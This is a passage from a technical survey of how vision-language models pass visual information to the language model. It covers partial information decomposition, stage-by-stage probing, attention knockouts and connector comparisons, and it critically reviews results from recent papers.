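$$h(t_1,v_1)-h(t_1,v_2)-h(t_2,v_1)+h(t_2,v_2)=0 .$$

The interaction term is always zero for visual tokens placed before the question. It can become nonzero at question positions as soon as they attend to the image, partly because normalisation alone makes a sum non-additive. A small value in an early layer is therefore weak evidence of fusion, and the analyst still needs patching to show that the interaction affects the answer.

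### Partial information decomposition

EMAP doesn't show whether the image and the text supply the same information or different information. Partial information decomposition (PID), which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010, addresses this. It divides the information that two sources, here an image $V$ and a text $L$, give about an answer $Y$ into four parts:

- redundant information $R$, which either source provides alone;
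- vision-unique information $U_V$, which only the image provides;
- language-unique information $U_L$, which only the text provides;
- synergistic information $S$, which is available only from the two together.

The parts must satisfy three identities:

$$I(V,L;Y)=R+U_V+U_L+S,\qquad I(V;Y)=R+U_V,\qquad I(L;Y)=R+U_L .$$

The standard example of synergy is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two bits is true. The traffic lights follow this pattern, because the answer is "no" exactly when the colour in the picture and the colour in the question differ. If both colours and both questions are equally common, the answer is still 50:50 given only the picture or only the question. $I(V;Y)$ and $I(L;Y)$ are therefore both zero, which makes $R$, $U_V$ and $U_L$ zero. The picture and the question together determine the answer, so $I(V,L;Y)$ is one bit, all of it synergy.

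In general, three identities are not enough to fix four unknowns, and an extra definition has to settle one of them. A simple choice is the minimum rule, $R=\min\{I(V;Y),I(L;Y)\}$. Nils Bertschinger and colleagues proposed another in 2014. They consider all joint distributions $Q$ that preserve the relation between image and answer and the relation between text and answer, and find the one with the least total information. Whatever the real distribution has beyond that is synergy:

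$$S=I(V,L;Y)-\min_{Q} I_Q(V,L;Y).$$

In the traffic-light example, neither source alone gives any information about the answer, so a $Q$ with random answers preserves both relations. The total information under this $Q$ is zero bits, so $S$ is again one bit.

The definitions can also give very different results. Suppose the answer must give the colour of a light, which only the picture shows, and the name of the street, which only the text mentions, with two equally likely possibilities for each. The picture and the text each provide one bit, for a total of two. Bertschinger's definition yields one vision-unique bit and one language-unique bit, as expected. The minimum rule yields one redundant bit and one synergistic bit, even though the two sources share no information.

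### Estimating the parts from a model

A VLM's vectors have thousands of dimensions and a benchmark has perhaps a few thousand questions, so counting how often each combination occurs is impossible. Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, simplify the vectors at each layer and then treat them as Gaussian:

1. Average the visual tokens into one vector and the question tokens into another.
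2. Use principal component analysis to keep the directions that account for 95 percent of the variance.
3. Train an invertible network, called a normalizing flow, to make the distribution approximately Gaussian. An invertible transformation doesn't change mutual information.
4. Compute each mutual information from a correlation $\rho$ as $-\tfrac12\log_2(1-\rho^2)$.
5. Get the four parts from the minimum rule and the identities.

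Dropping components and assuming a Gaussian distribution both introduce errors, and averaging can hide small objects.

Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, use Bertschinger's definition and start from the model's predictions. They run each multiple-choice question three times: once normally, once with the image's vectors replaced by random noise, and once with the text's vectors replaced by random noise. The noise has the same mean and spread as the vectors it replaces. If the model's total score for the possible answers is too low, they replace its prediction with equal probabilities for each answer. An existing estimator, BATCH, then trains small networks on these predictions and the averaged input vectors to find the distribution $Q$ with the least total information.

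The pooling method seems to matter very little. For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the synergy on MMBench was 1.112 whether the researchers averaged the vectors, took their maximum or used the last one. They regard this as evidence that the method for estimating synergy is robust. It may also mean that the estimate comes almost entirely from the three predictions.

### Layer by layer in LLaVA

Wu and colleagues applied their method to LLaVA-1.5 7B and LLaVA-1.6 7B, using at least 900 correctly answered questions from each of six GQA question types. In LLaVA-1.5, vision-unique information was highest at layer 0 or 1 and then fell. Language-unique information dipped around layer 13, rose steeply from about layer 19 and made up roughly 82 percent of the total at the end. LLaVA-1.6 had almost the same profile. They conclude that the model translates visual evidence into its language representation early and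 then computes its answer in that representation, instead of combining image and text at the end.

Synergy stayed small, but it was larger than the abstract's figure of below 2 percent. In the paper's table, the last-layer values average 5.7 percent of the total and reach 11 percent for questions about an object's category.

The table below shows the knockout check on LLaVA-1.6, in which the question tokens could not attend to the image in any layer. Each cell gives the last-layer value in bits before and after the knockout.

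| Question type | Vision-unique | Language-unique | Synergy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a relation | 0.72 → 0.85 | 21.48 → 23.14 | 0.85 → 1.07 | 23.20 → 25.20 |
| Logic about objects | 0.84 → 0.90 | 14.09 → 14.63 | 0.45 → 0.49 | 15.45 → 16.09 |
| Say where something is | 0.00 → 0.00 | 27.98 → 30.63 | 1.00 → 1.25 | 29.02 → 31.93 |
| Compare attributes | 0.08 → 0.01 | 23.23 → 23.14 | 0.83 → 0.82 | 24.40 → 24.24 |
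| Choose an attribute | 2.33 → 2.47 | 13.73 → 13.27 | 1.85 → 1.76 | 19.18 → 18.77 |
| Choose a category | 5.20 → 5.43 | 14.17 → 13.79 | 3.50 → 3.37 | 30.56 → 30.29 |

Wu and colleagues predicted that the knockout would trap information in the visual tokens and force the model to compensate, raising vision-unique information, synergy and the total. All three rose for two of the six question types. They attribute the exceptions to differences between the tasks, such as how much redundant information each offers.

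The language-unique column is a bigger problem for the paper's account. If the information in the late question tokens had come from the image, blocking their access to the image should have removed most of it. Instead, the language-unique part changed by −3 to +10 percent. One possible reason is that the target $Y$, according to the appendix, is the model's own score for the correct answer. A model that can no longer combine question and image properly may produce scores that depend more on the question, which would keep the language-unique part high. The knockout would then have changed $Y$ as well as blocking access to the image.

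The absolute values also can't be right as they stand. Twenty bits are enough to distinguish about a million equally likely answers, far more than these questions have. If $Y$ is a continuous score, the Gaussian formula gives 20 bits only for a correlation within a trillionth of 1. The minimum rule should make either the vision-unique or the language-unique part exactly zero, but both are above zero for most question types. Adding up separate decompositions over many dimensions could explain both problems. Wu and colleagues advise caution about the absolute values and rely on the trends, but the trends come from the same calculation.

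### Comparisons across many models

Xiu and colleagues studied 26 models from 11 families, ranging from 0.5 to 90 billion parameters. Redundant and vision-unique information were generally small, so most of the differences were in synergy and language-unique information. Synergy was high on MMBench, a test of general visual reasoning, and on POPE. Language-unique information dominated on Reefknot, which covers relations between objects, and on PMC-VQA, a medical dataset. The families also differed consistently, with more synergy in Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 and more language-unique information in Gemma 3 and Cambrian. On MMBench, for example, synergy was 1.112 for Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 0.167 for Gemma 3 4B.

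The table gives rank correlations across the 26 models.

| Dataset | Synergy and accuracy | Language-unique information and accuracy | Synergy and accuracy lost without the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| POPE | 0.74 | −0.01 | 0.74 |
| Reefknot | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

More accurate models had more synergy, especially on the first two datasets, but part of this relationship may reflect how well the models follow instructions. Xiu and colleagues count an answer as correct only if the first token is the right letter, so a model that replies in sentences loses accuracy. Such a model also gives the letters low scores, which tends to make its predicted probabilities equal and therefore uninformative. The last column is weaker evidence than it seems, since synergy already depends on how the prediction changes when noise replaces the image.

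Using letters for the answer options may also explain why vision-unique and redundant information were small. In the image-only run, the model isn't given what the letters stand for. In a published example about a car and its window, all four models gave each letter a probability of 0.25 in this run. Anything the image contributes then has to appear as synergy, even if the model only recognised an object and matched it to an option. POPE, which uses yes-or-no questions, was the only dataset with substantial redundancy.

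*Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found broadly similar patterns in 20 VLMs on six benchmarks. It used the same estimator, so the estimator's errors could affect both studies. Its fine-tuning experiment is more independent evidence that the estimates capture something real. The experiment gave extra weight to training examples that seemed to offer unused synergy and less weight to examples that the model could answer from the text. Qwen2.5-VL 7B then scored 64.3 percent on MMStar, compared with 62.0 after ordinary fine-tuning and 63.0 after fine-tuning on examples chosen by the effect of removing the image. Gemma 3 12B scored lower on MMStar with this method than after ordinary fine-tuning.

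They also combined PID with the change-one-input test in models that process video and sound. They kept the clip the same but replaced the question "Is the violin playing the high pitch?" with "Which instrument is being played?", which requires less listening. The synergy between video and sound fell considerably in late layers, while the information unique to each changed little in earlier layers. This is one illustrative example, but it shows that the measured fusion depends on the task as well as the model.

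*GEOPID* (Kim, Zhang et al., 2026) uses the same four names for different quantities. It finds directions that visual and text tokens share and directions specific to one of them, then measures how much information about the correct answer the last token's vector carries along each. It measures synergy outside the main directions of both, by comparing matching and mismatched image-text pairs. For questions that require looking at the picture, the redundant, vision-unique, language-unique and synergistic values were 0.22, 1.34, 0.90 and 3.56 times the total information in that vector. These values add up to about six times the total, which violates the PID identities, so an analyst can't compare them with percentages from the other studies.

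### Training stages and layers

Xiu and colleagues also repeated LLaVA-1.5's training and measured the parts at several checkpoints. Synergy and language-unique information both stayed low while only the connector was training, then rose once the language model was training too, with synergy rising more in the 7B model and language-unique information more in the 13B model. They conclude that the model learns fusion in this second stage. However, the frozen language model could already read the questions in the first stage, so the low language-unique values suggest that the model wasn't yet giving the answer letters much probability. The model may already have had some ability to use the image that this measure didn't detect.

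To compare layers, Xiu and colleagues applied the logit lens and decomposed the resulting predictions. Synergy appeared in the middle to late layers and rose sharply at the last one, while language-unique information usually peaked just before the end and then dropped. This looks like the opposite of Wu and colleagues' result, even though both studies include LLaVA-1.5 7B. The sharp rise may be partly due to the lens, because it reproduces the model's real prediction only at the last layer. For Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3 8B, the lens gave no meaningful predictions at intermediate layers, and Xiu and colleagues left those models out of the comparison.

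### Where "language-unique" information comes from

The two studies also use "language" to mean different things. Xiu and colleagues use it for the text that enters the model, and they measure what the model can answer when noise replaces the image. Wu and colleagues use it for the question positions at a given layer, which may already hold information from the image.

In the traffic-light example, the picture and the question provide one bit of synergy about the answer as inputs. Suppose that at layer 12 the model copies the colour from the visual tokens to the question tokens, compares it with the colour in the question and stores "yes" or "no" there. From then on, the question positions contain the whole answer, and the visual positions alone still provide no information about it. A decomposition of the vectors at layer 20 gives one bit of language-unique information and no synergy, although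 the model has combined the two inputs. The text-mediated path would therefore produce a late rise in language-unique information, so such a rise is not evidence against fusion.

It could equally come from the wording of the questions, because some questions make certain answers more likely whatever the picture shows. An analyst can rule this out by using a single question, such as "What colour is the traffic light?", with many different photographs. Because the text is always the same, it provides no information about which answer is correct, and any information about the colour in the late question tokens must have come from the image. Blocking access to the image in every layer, both for these tokens and for any template markers between the image and the question, should reduce this information to zero. If an estimator still gives a value of several bits after the block, the error is in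 the estimator or the code.

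## Finding where visual information is lost

Each method covered so far tests one part of the model. An analyst can find out whether the encoder, the connector or the language model is the bottleneck by running the same task at several stages and seeing where performance falls.

### Running one task at every stage

1. Choose a task with a fixed set of answers, and measure how often the model is right without the image.
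2. Train a probe on the patch vectors, keeping their positions.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the visual tokens that leave the connector.
4. Repeat this for the visual tokens at several layers of the language model, and separately for the last position of the prompt.
5. Score the model's own answers on the same test images.
6. Replace the image with a sentence that states the fact, to check that the language model can answer when it has the information as text.

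Suppose red and green lights are equally common, and accuracy is 97 percent on the patch vectors, 95 percent after the connector, 96 percent on the visual tokens at layer 12, 62 percent at the last position in layer 24, and 60 percent in the answers. Given the sentence instead of the image, the model is right 99 percent of the time. The connector passed the colour on, and the model can answer the question once it has the colour, so the problem is most likely in the transfer from the visual tokens to the last position. Patching and knockout can then narrow down the layers.

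| Encoder | Connector | Middle layers | Answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | low | the encoder lost the fact, the resolution was too low, or the probe is too weak |
| high | low | low | low | the connector lost the fact or made it hard to read |
| high | low | high | high | the probe is too weak for the connector's output |
| high | high | high | low | the language model doesn't use the fact, or can't express it in the required format |
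| low | low | low | high | the probes are too weak, or the model can guess from the text |

Processing alone cannot add information (the data processing inequality), so if probe accuracy rises from one stage to a later one, either the earlier probe was too weak or the later stage also used information from the text.

A fall in accuracy from the probe to the VLM is harder to interpret because the two do different tasks. The probe is trained on labelled examples to choose between a few classes, while the VLM has to process the question, locate the right object and generate an answer, usually without training on that task.

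### Dog breeds, counting and positions

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, compared these stages in BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, leaving out the middle layers. They trained a linear probe on the average of each image's vectors and a similar probe on the average of the language model's output vectors. The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the 7B models. Guessing would give about 7 percent on the first two tasks and 25 percent on the others.

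| Task | Model | Encoder | Connector | Output vectors | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | LLaVA-1.5 | 96.8 | 95.8 | 91.1 | 90.2 |
| | InstructBLIP | 98.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 70.0 |
| Dog breeds | LLaVA-1.5 | 91.9 | 88.7 | 25.9 | 19.9 |
| | InstructBLIP | 93.6 | 92.6 | 28.5 | 12.0 |
| Counting up to four | LLaVA-1.5 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| | InstructBLIP | 96.6 | 95.6 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
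| Relative position | LLaVA-1.5 | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| | InstructBLIP | 50.4 | 57.0 | 27.7 | 26.8 |

For dog breeds, accuracy drops by about 3 points in LLaVA's connector and by more than 60 in its language model. InstructBLIP's result for everyday objects looks more like a problem with expressing the information in its answers, since a probe on its output vectors is right 95 percent of the time, while its answers are right only 70 percent of the time.

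Chandhok and colleagues attribute the result on breeds to the joint training of the connector and language model. Only 0.17 percent of LLaVA's 665,000 instruction examples concern dog breeds. A larger language model narrows the gap between naming and probe accuracy but doesn't close it. LLaVA-NeXT named 31.0 percent of breeds correctly with 7 billion parameters and 49.4 percent with 34 billion, while the accuracy of the probe on its connector stayed at about 87 percent.

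LLaVA-1.5 13B answered 74.0 percent of relative-position questions correctly, while the probe on its encoder scored only 50.5 percent. A language model without the image scored 25.6 percent, so the text alone can't explain LLaVA's accuracy. The encoder's output must therefore contain much more information about position than the probe found, which contradicts Chandhok and colleagues' conclusion that the CLIP encoder fails to capture how objects are arranged. The probe scores are probably low because the researchers averaged the vectors.

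### Hidden in plain sight

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared VLMs with their own encoders on six tasks that depend on seeing, not on knowledge. They used four encoders, each joined to the language model Vicuna by a two-layer MLP, and read the answers from the encoders with very simple methods:

- For three matching tasks, one picture has a marked point and a second picture has four. The readout chooses the point whose patch vector has the highest cosine similarity to the first. The match can be the same part of an animal or object (semantic correspondence), a part with the same function (affordance), or the same spot in a scene under different light or from another angle (low-level matching).
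- For depth, a small trained network predicts a depth map, and the readout compares the average depth in two boxes.
- For the odd one out among three or four objects, the readout picks the image whose summary vector is least similar to the others.
- For art style, it compares the matrix $FF^{\top}$, where $F$ holds the patch vectors as columns. This matrix records which features occur together but not where they occur.

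The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the encoders and the VLMs built on them. "Blank" means the VLM received an empty image.

| Task | DINOv2 | VLM | Blank | CLIP | VLM | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic correspondence | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 | 38.4 | 29.7 | 29.8 |
| Low-level matching | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 | 53.2 | 18.1 | 24.5 |
| Affordance | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 | 29.5 | 17.1 | 14.9 |
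| Depth | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 85.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 |
| Odd one out | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 | 50.3 | 32.8 | 30.7 |
| Art style | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 | 76.1 | 53.8 | 43.9 |

Each of the four encoders beat the VLM built on it on every task. DINOv2 was the best encoder on five of the six tasks, but its VLM was not the best VLM on any task. The average drop from encoder to VLM was largest for low-level matching, at 45 points. Fu and colleagues report that the smallest drop was for depth, at 21.7 points, but their table shows a drop of about 15 points for semantic correspondence.

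The same readouts, applied to the vectors inside the projector and the language model, generally stayed accurate, apart from some sharp falls in the last layer. On this evidence, the loss occurs entirely after the connector. Adding as many as ten trained vectors to the prompt brought only a small gain, so the prompt's wording doesn't seem to be the main problem.

In a final experiment, they fine-tuned the encoder, the projector or the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, with 16.7 million trainable parameters in each case. Tuning the language model brought the largest gains on most tasks. It also made the models less likely to favour certain answer letters. Fu and colleagues measured this with the total variation distance between the model's answers $p$ and the correct answers $q$,

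$$\mathrm{TV}=\tfrac12\sum_a |p(a)-q(a)| .$$

If each of the four letters is correct equally often and the model always answers A, the distance is 0.75. On low-level matching, the distance started at 0.494. It fell to 0.121 after tuning the language model and to 0.364 after tuning the projector, but was 0.500 after tuning the encoder.

This is good evidence that the visual tokens held usable information, because the language model learned to answer better from the same tokens. It is weaker evidence about how much the connector loses, because the three parts don't have the same opportunity to improve the answers, even with equal numbers of parameters. Only the language model can directly learn which letters to write and in what format.

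The comparison between encoder and VLM also favours the encoder. In the matching tasks, the readout receives the coordinates of the marked points, while the VLM has to find small circles and read the letters beside them in two pictures joined into one. Locating and reading these marks may be much of the difficulty, and tuning the language model did increase its attention to the points and letters. The scores of 15 to 18 percent on four-way questions also suggest a problem with the answers, because blind guessing should give about 25 percent.

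According to the paper, the language model stayed frozen while the projector was trained. A language model that has never adapted to visual tokens would probably use them poorly. This can't be the whole explanation, since Fu and colleagues saw similar falls in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, which had more extensive multimodal training. One exception was InternVL on tasks where its encoder also did badly.

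### Visual content inside the language model

In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at the middle layers, mainly in LLaVA-OneVision 7B. They studied the value vectors of the visual tokens, which later tokens receive when they attend to the image. They tested every layer and head on six tasks and reported the best result. Higher is better in all rows.

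| Task | After the connector | Best values in the language model | Original encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating an object from its background | 24.2 | 26.2 | 27.3 |
| Finding the same object in several images | 58.4 | 61.6 | 62.0 |
| Outlining a named class of object | 51.1 | 54.6 | 59.1 |
| Outlining a described object | 59.6 | 64.8 | 61.7 |
| Matching parts of objects | 36.9 | 46.1 | 41.6 |
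| Following an object through a video | 57.4 | 65.8 | 59.8 |

The values scored higher than the connector's output on every task, presumably because the language model makes existing information easier to read, but picking the best of many heads also tends to raise their scores. Performance on outlining or separating objects peaked at layers 14 and 15 and then fell steeply. Performance on the matching tasks rose in layers 7 to 10 and then declined slowly.

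The original encoder, SigLIP, beat the connector's output on all six tasks, by 2 to 8 points. LLaVA-OneVision's developers also trained the encoder further, so the table compares the original SigLIP with the output of a changed encoder and a connector together. Either could have caused the loss. Liu and colleagues attribute it to the changed encoder. Measuring that encoder's output before the connector would show which is responsible.

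They then compared the values with the model's answers on the same questions. The table's third column of results shows how often the values gave the right answer and the model gave a wrong one. The last column shows how often random guesses would be right when the model is wrong.

| Task | Model right | Values right | Only values right | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching parts of objects | 36.0 | 41.0 | 7.5 | 16.0 |
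| Art style | 53.8 | 81.1 | 33.3 | 23.1 |
| Visual similarity | 79.3 | 91.1 | 18.5 | 10.4 |

Liu and colleagues emphasise the 33.3 percent of art style questions as cases where the model has information but doesn't use it. Each question has only two options, so some of these right answers must be luck. Correcting for guessing leaves about 20 percent of the questions for art style and 16 percent for visual similarity. For matching, the values did worse than chance on the questions the model got wrong, so this test gives no evidence of unused information there.

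Some visual information may hurt performance. In some heads, the keys of the visual tokens hardly changed from one image to another. When the researchers stopped text tokens from attending to these keys in the last ten layers, accuracy on POPE rose from 78.1 to 81.2 percent. Doing the same in early layers lowered performance significantly. The researchers conclude that visual tokens in the late layers carry misleading artefacts, although the gain could also come from text tokens attending more to other tokens.

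Placing relevant text before the image also improved the values. For photographs of highways at night, a sentence naming the time and place raised the score for outlining objects from 63.4 to 68.2. An unrelated sentence gave 63.2, and one naming the wrong time and place gave 62.1. Because the score for a given image depends partly on the text before it, the analyst should use the same text at every stage.

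Another test for unused information is to make the evidence more prominent. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) masks attention at inference to highlight the image regions that hold the evidence. This raised accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without further training. The information must have reached the language model, because highlighting it could hardly have helped otherwise.

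### Visual representations for text

A VLM can also fail to use visual representations when there is no image. In *A Failure of Imagination*, Singh, He and Linzen (2026) tested whether learning to read images helps a language model with text that describes a picture. They wrote short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums one line at a time, in shuffled order. The model had to count each kind of shape from either the drawing or the code, and its answer was marked correct only if both counts were right.

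Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral did far better with the drawing than with the code. With the code, they did about as well as Qwen2.5 and Mistral NeMo, the corresponding models without visual training. Examples and step-by-step reasoning did not change this. LLaVA scored only 6 percent even with the drawing, so the researchers left it out of the main comparison.

A linear probe could predict the number of rectangles from the model's vectors for the code about equally well whether or not the model had visual training. Both versions scored well above a randomly initialised model. The researchers also trained linear maps to match the vectors for the code with DINOv2's vectors for the drawing, but visual training brought no consistent advantage.

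They then trained a copy of Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the student, to produce from the code the vectors that the original model, the teacher, produces from the drawing. With $h_S^{(\ell)}$ and $h_T^{(\ell)}$ the student's and teacher's vectors at layer $\ell$, each scaled to unit length, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{Ld}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big\lVert h_S^{(\ell)}-h_T^{(\ell)}\big\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $d$ the width. The vectors come from the marker that opens the model's reply. Neither model saw the counting question or the correct counts during this training. The student nevertheless counted better from code, including drawings with up to eight shapes when it had trained on no more than four. The gains were modest when the prompt contained examples.

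This study does not measure loss at the connector, because the code never passes through it, but it shows that a VLM's skill with images does not necessarily extend to text. A model might therefore fail step 6 of the stage-by-stage procedure because it handles the description badly, even though it can use the same fact from an image. A short statement such as "the light is red" is less likely to cause this problem than a list of coordinates.

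The student learned to count by copying the teacher's marker, so the marker must already have held information about the shapes. The language model had moved that information out of the visual tokens before anyone asked about it.

### When one token carries the image

In some models, a single token carries most of the visual information that reaches the text. In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) compared "native" multimodal models with models built on a pretrained language model. The native models, Chameleon and Emu3, are trained from scratch to produce both images and text. They turn an image into discrete codes, so they need no connector. The others include LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U.

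All the models place an end-of-image token between the image and the text. The researchers blocked the text tokens from attending either to this token or to all the visual tokens before it. They tested question answering (VQAv2), captioning (COCO and Flickr30k) and a prompt to name an animal from ImageNet, with scores from 0 to about 1.

| Model | Blocked for text tokens | VQAv2 | COCO | Flickr30k | ImageNet |
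|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon 7B | nothing | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| | end-of-image token | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| | visual tokens | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Emu3 | nothing | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| | end-of-image token | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| | visual tokens | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | nothing | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| | end-of-image token | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
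| | visual tokens | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Chameleon can still name animals well when its text tokens can't attend to the visual tokens, but hardly at all when they can't attend to the end-of-image token. That token has attended to the whole image and holds the information the text tokens use. Emu3 shows a weaker form of this pattern, except on VQAv2, where blocking the visual tokens lowers performance more than blocking the end-of-image token. LLaVA-OneVision spreads the information over many visual tokens.

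LLaVA's score of exactly 0.00 on VQAv2 is suspicious, because a model should still get some answers right by guessing without using the image, especially on yes-or-no questions. The block may have disrupted the model's output as well as hiding the image, as it seems to have done when InternVL2 responded with apologies.

Patching confirmed the role of the end-of-image token. The researchers took the token's vector from a run on a picture of one animal and inserted it into a run on a picture of another. At the layers where this worked best, the first animal became more likely than the second in about 90 percent of cases in Chameleon and 75 percent in Emu3. The patch had no measurable effect in LLaVA.

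Attention weights are a partly misleading guide to which tokens carry visual information in Chameleon. In the model's middle and late layers, the last image token received 66 to 86 percent of the attention that text gave to the image. But its nearest neighbours among other images almost never showed the same animal, so it seems to hold little information about the picture and probably acts as an attention sink. The end-of-image token received much less attention in these layers, but its neighbours matched the animal far more often.

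Training can make models less dependent on the narrow gate. After the researchers fine-tuned the native models with the end-of-image token masked, performance without the token came close to normal. They suggest that the gate arises from a combination of three factors: producing images as well as text, training from scratch, and using an image encoder that captures only low-level features. Janus and VILA-U also produce images but have no narrow gate, so producing images isn't enough to cause one. With only two native model families, the researchers can't separate the effects of the other two factors.

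An analyst working with a native model should therefore treat the end-of-image token as a separate stage. If it is grouped with the text tokens, blocking the visual tokens may make it seem that the model doesn't use the image.

### Changing only the connector

Every comparison so far uses finished models. To test more directly whether the connector is the bottleneck, one can replace it and retrain the model with the same data, encoder and language model. If another connector does much better on the same encoder output, the encoder had supplied the information. If every connector gives about the same result, the limit is probably elsewhere.

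In 2024, the developers of Idefics2 found that cross-attention performed better than token insertion when they kept the pretrained networks frozen, but worse when they trained those networks too. The MM1 and DeCo comparisons, described earlier, differed on how much the type of connector matters. Published cross-attention models performed much worse than insertion models on charts and documents, so cross-attention itself looked like the problem.

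In *CASA* (revised 2026), Böhle and colleagues break the difference between cross-attention and insertion into five parts and try changing most of them separately.

| Aspect | Token insertion | Cross-attention | Effect of making cross-attention more like insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | text and image share them | the image has its own | small loss from sharing them |
| Attention | one softmax over text and image, both with positions | image only | about the same average when recent text is added |
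| Number of layers | no extra layers | one added beside each self-attention layer | small loss from replacing every second self-attention layer instead |
| Visual tokens | change in every layer | stay fixed | average score rises from 54.7 to 56.0 with feed-forward updates |
| Earlier images | remain visible | only the latest is visible | Video-MME rises from 56.9 to 59.0 with all frames visible |

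Updating the visual tokens raised the average score, mainly by improving results on documents and on text in photographs. It also increased the memory needed for training by about three quarters. These scores come from a smaller experiment with a frozen encoder, so they aren't comparable with those below.

### The remaining gap

The main comparison has two settings, both with Qwen2.5-VL's vision encoder. In the first, Böhle and colleagues started from Helium1-2B, a language model with no visual training, and trained one version with insertion and one with cross-attention. For both versions, they used the same public data and trained the whole language model. In the second, they froze Qwen2.5-VL 3B's language model and trained only new cross-attention layers and the last four vision encoder blocks.

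| Benchmark | Helium, insertion | Helium, cross-attention | Qwen, insertion | Qwen, cross-attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 80.0 | 75.9 | 83.1 | 80.3 |
| DocVQA | 87.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 87.0 |
| InfographicVQA | 55.3 | 51.8 | 75.1 | 57.4 |
| OCRBench | 745 | 722 | 796 | 783 |
| TextVQA | 74.4 | 73.8 | 79.6 | 76.3 |
| RealWorldQA | 59.6 | 58.0 | 60.4 | 61.3 |
| AI2D | 64.6 | 66.2 | 79.6 | 74.0 |
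| GQA | 54.0 | 54.3 | 61.0 | 59.0 |
| MME | 1,676 | 1,731 | 2,224 | 1,910 |

With Helium, cross-attention is 1.5 percent worse on average but slightly better on three benchmarks. The gap is largest for charts and infographics. With Qwen, cross-attention is 6.8 percent worse on average, and the InfographicVQA score falls by almost 18 points.

The Helium setting is the better test of the connector, because both versions had the same training. Qwen's developers had trained its language model with inserted tokens on far more data, while the new cross-attention layers were trained for only 25,000 steps. The cross-attention version also trained on images reduced to at most 952 × 952 pixels, which could hurt its results on large infographics with small print. Most of the 18-point gap may therefore come from these training differences rather than from cross-attention.

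mPLUG-Owl3 2B, an earlier cross-attention model of similar size, scored 48.5 on ChartQA, 31.5 points below Helium with insertion. In the matched comparison, the gap is only 4.1 points, so the training data, the encoder and other parts of the recipe seem to explain most of the apparent weakness of cross-attention. *CASA* doesn't show which of the five differences causes the remaining gap on charts.

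### Answers from compressed video frames

The video experiments are a stricter test of what can pass through a narrow connection. In the efficient version of the Qwen model, each text token can cross-attend only to the latest frame. Qwen's template places a marker after each frame. The marker cross-attends to that frame, and later text tokens can attend to the marker through ordinary self-attention. When the model answers a question, it therefore has the last frame and one or a few compressed vectors for each earlier frame.

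After training on video, this model scored 3.9 percent below the original Qwen2.5-VL on average, but it did better on MLVU, a benchmark of long videos, scoring 66.2 to the original's 65.2. Giving it direct access to all frames raised its MLVU score to 67.9.

Böhle and colleagues infer that the markers effectively store the earlier frames. This is likely, but the model might also answer some questions from the last frame or from the wording of the question. They don't report a test in which the model loses access to the markers. The knockout from *The Narrow Gate* would test this by blocking the text after the last frame from attending to any of the earlier markers and counting how many answers change.

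### Training data, resolution and token count

Poor performance on a visual task can come from a missing skill rather than a bottleneck in the architecture. For example, VLMs have long estimated distances much less accurately than specialised vision models. *DepthLM* (2026) closed this gap without changing the architecture or the loss, by fine-tuning on text with a few labelled points per image. The obstacles were showing the model which pixel the question was about and allowing for differences between cameras. The first may also have held back the models in *Hidden in plain sight*, which had to find marked points and boxes.

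Training data may also affect LLaVA's results on relative position. About 35 percent of LLaVA-1.5's instruction data concerns spatial relations, compared with about 26 percent for LLaVA-NeXT. The 7B version of LLaVA-1.5 answered 63.0 percent of questions correctly, and the 7B version of LLaVA-NeXT answered 37.6 percent correctly. Chandhok and colleagues offer the difference in data as a possible explanation, but the models differ in other ways. Training one model on different shares of spatial examples would test this directly.

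Token count is often confounded with connector type. Böhle and colleagues also trained Helium with a Q-Former that reduces up to 1,156 visual tokens to 128 or 32.

| Tasks | Insertion, up to 1,156 tokens | Q-Former, 128 tokens | Q-Former, 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts and documents | 74.2 | 62.7 | 56.0 |
| Text in photographs | 74.5 | 70.8 | 67.0 |
| General questions | 60.6 | 57.8 | 56.9 |

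Going from 128 to 32 tokens changes only the token count and lowers the score on charts and documents by 6.7 points. Going from full insertion to 128 tokens lowers it by 11.5 points, but changes both the token count and the type of connector. Testing a connector that averages neighbouring patches down to 128 tokens would separate the two effects. If it also scored about 63, the lower token count would explain the loss. If it scored close to 74, the loss would come from the Q-Former, or at least from how it was trained. The experiments with retrained Q-Formers showed that a connector can have room for information that it never learned to pass on.

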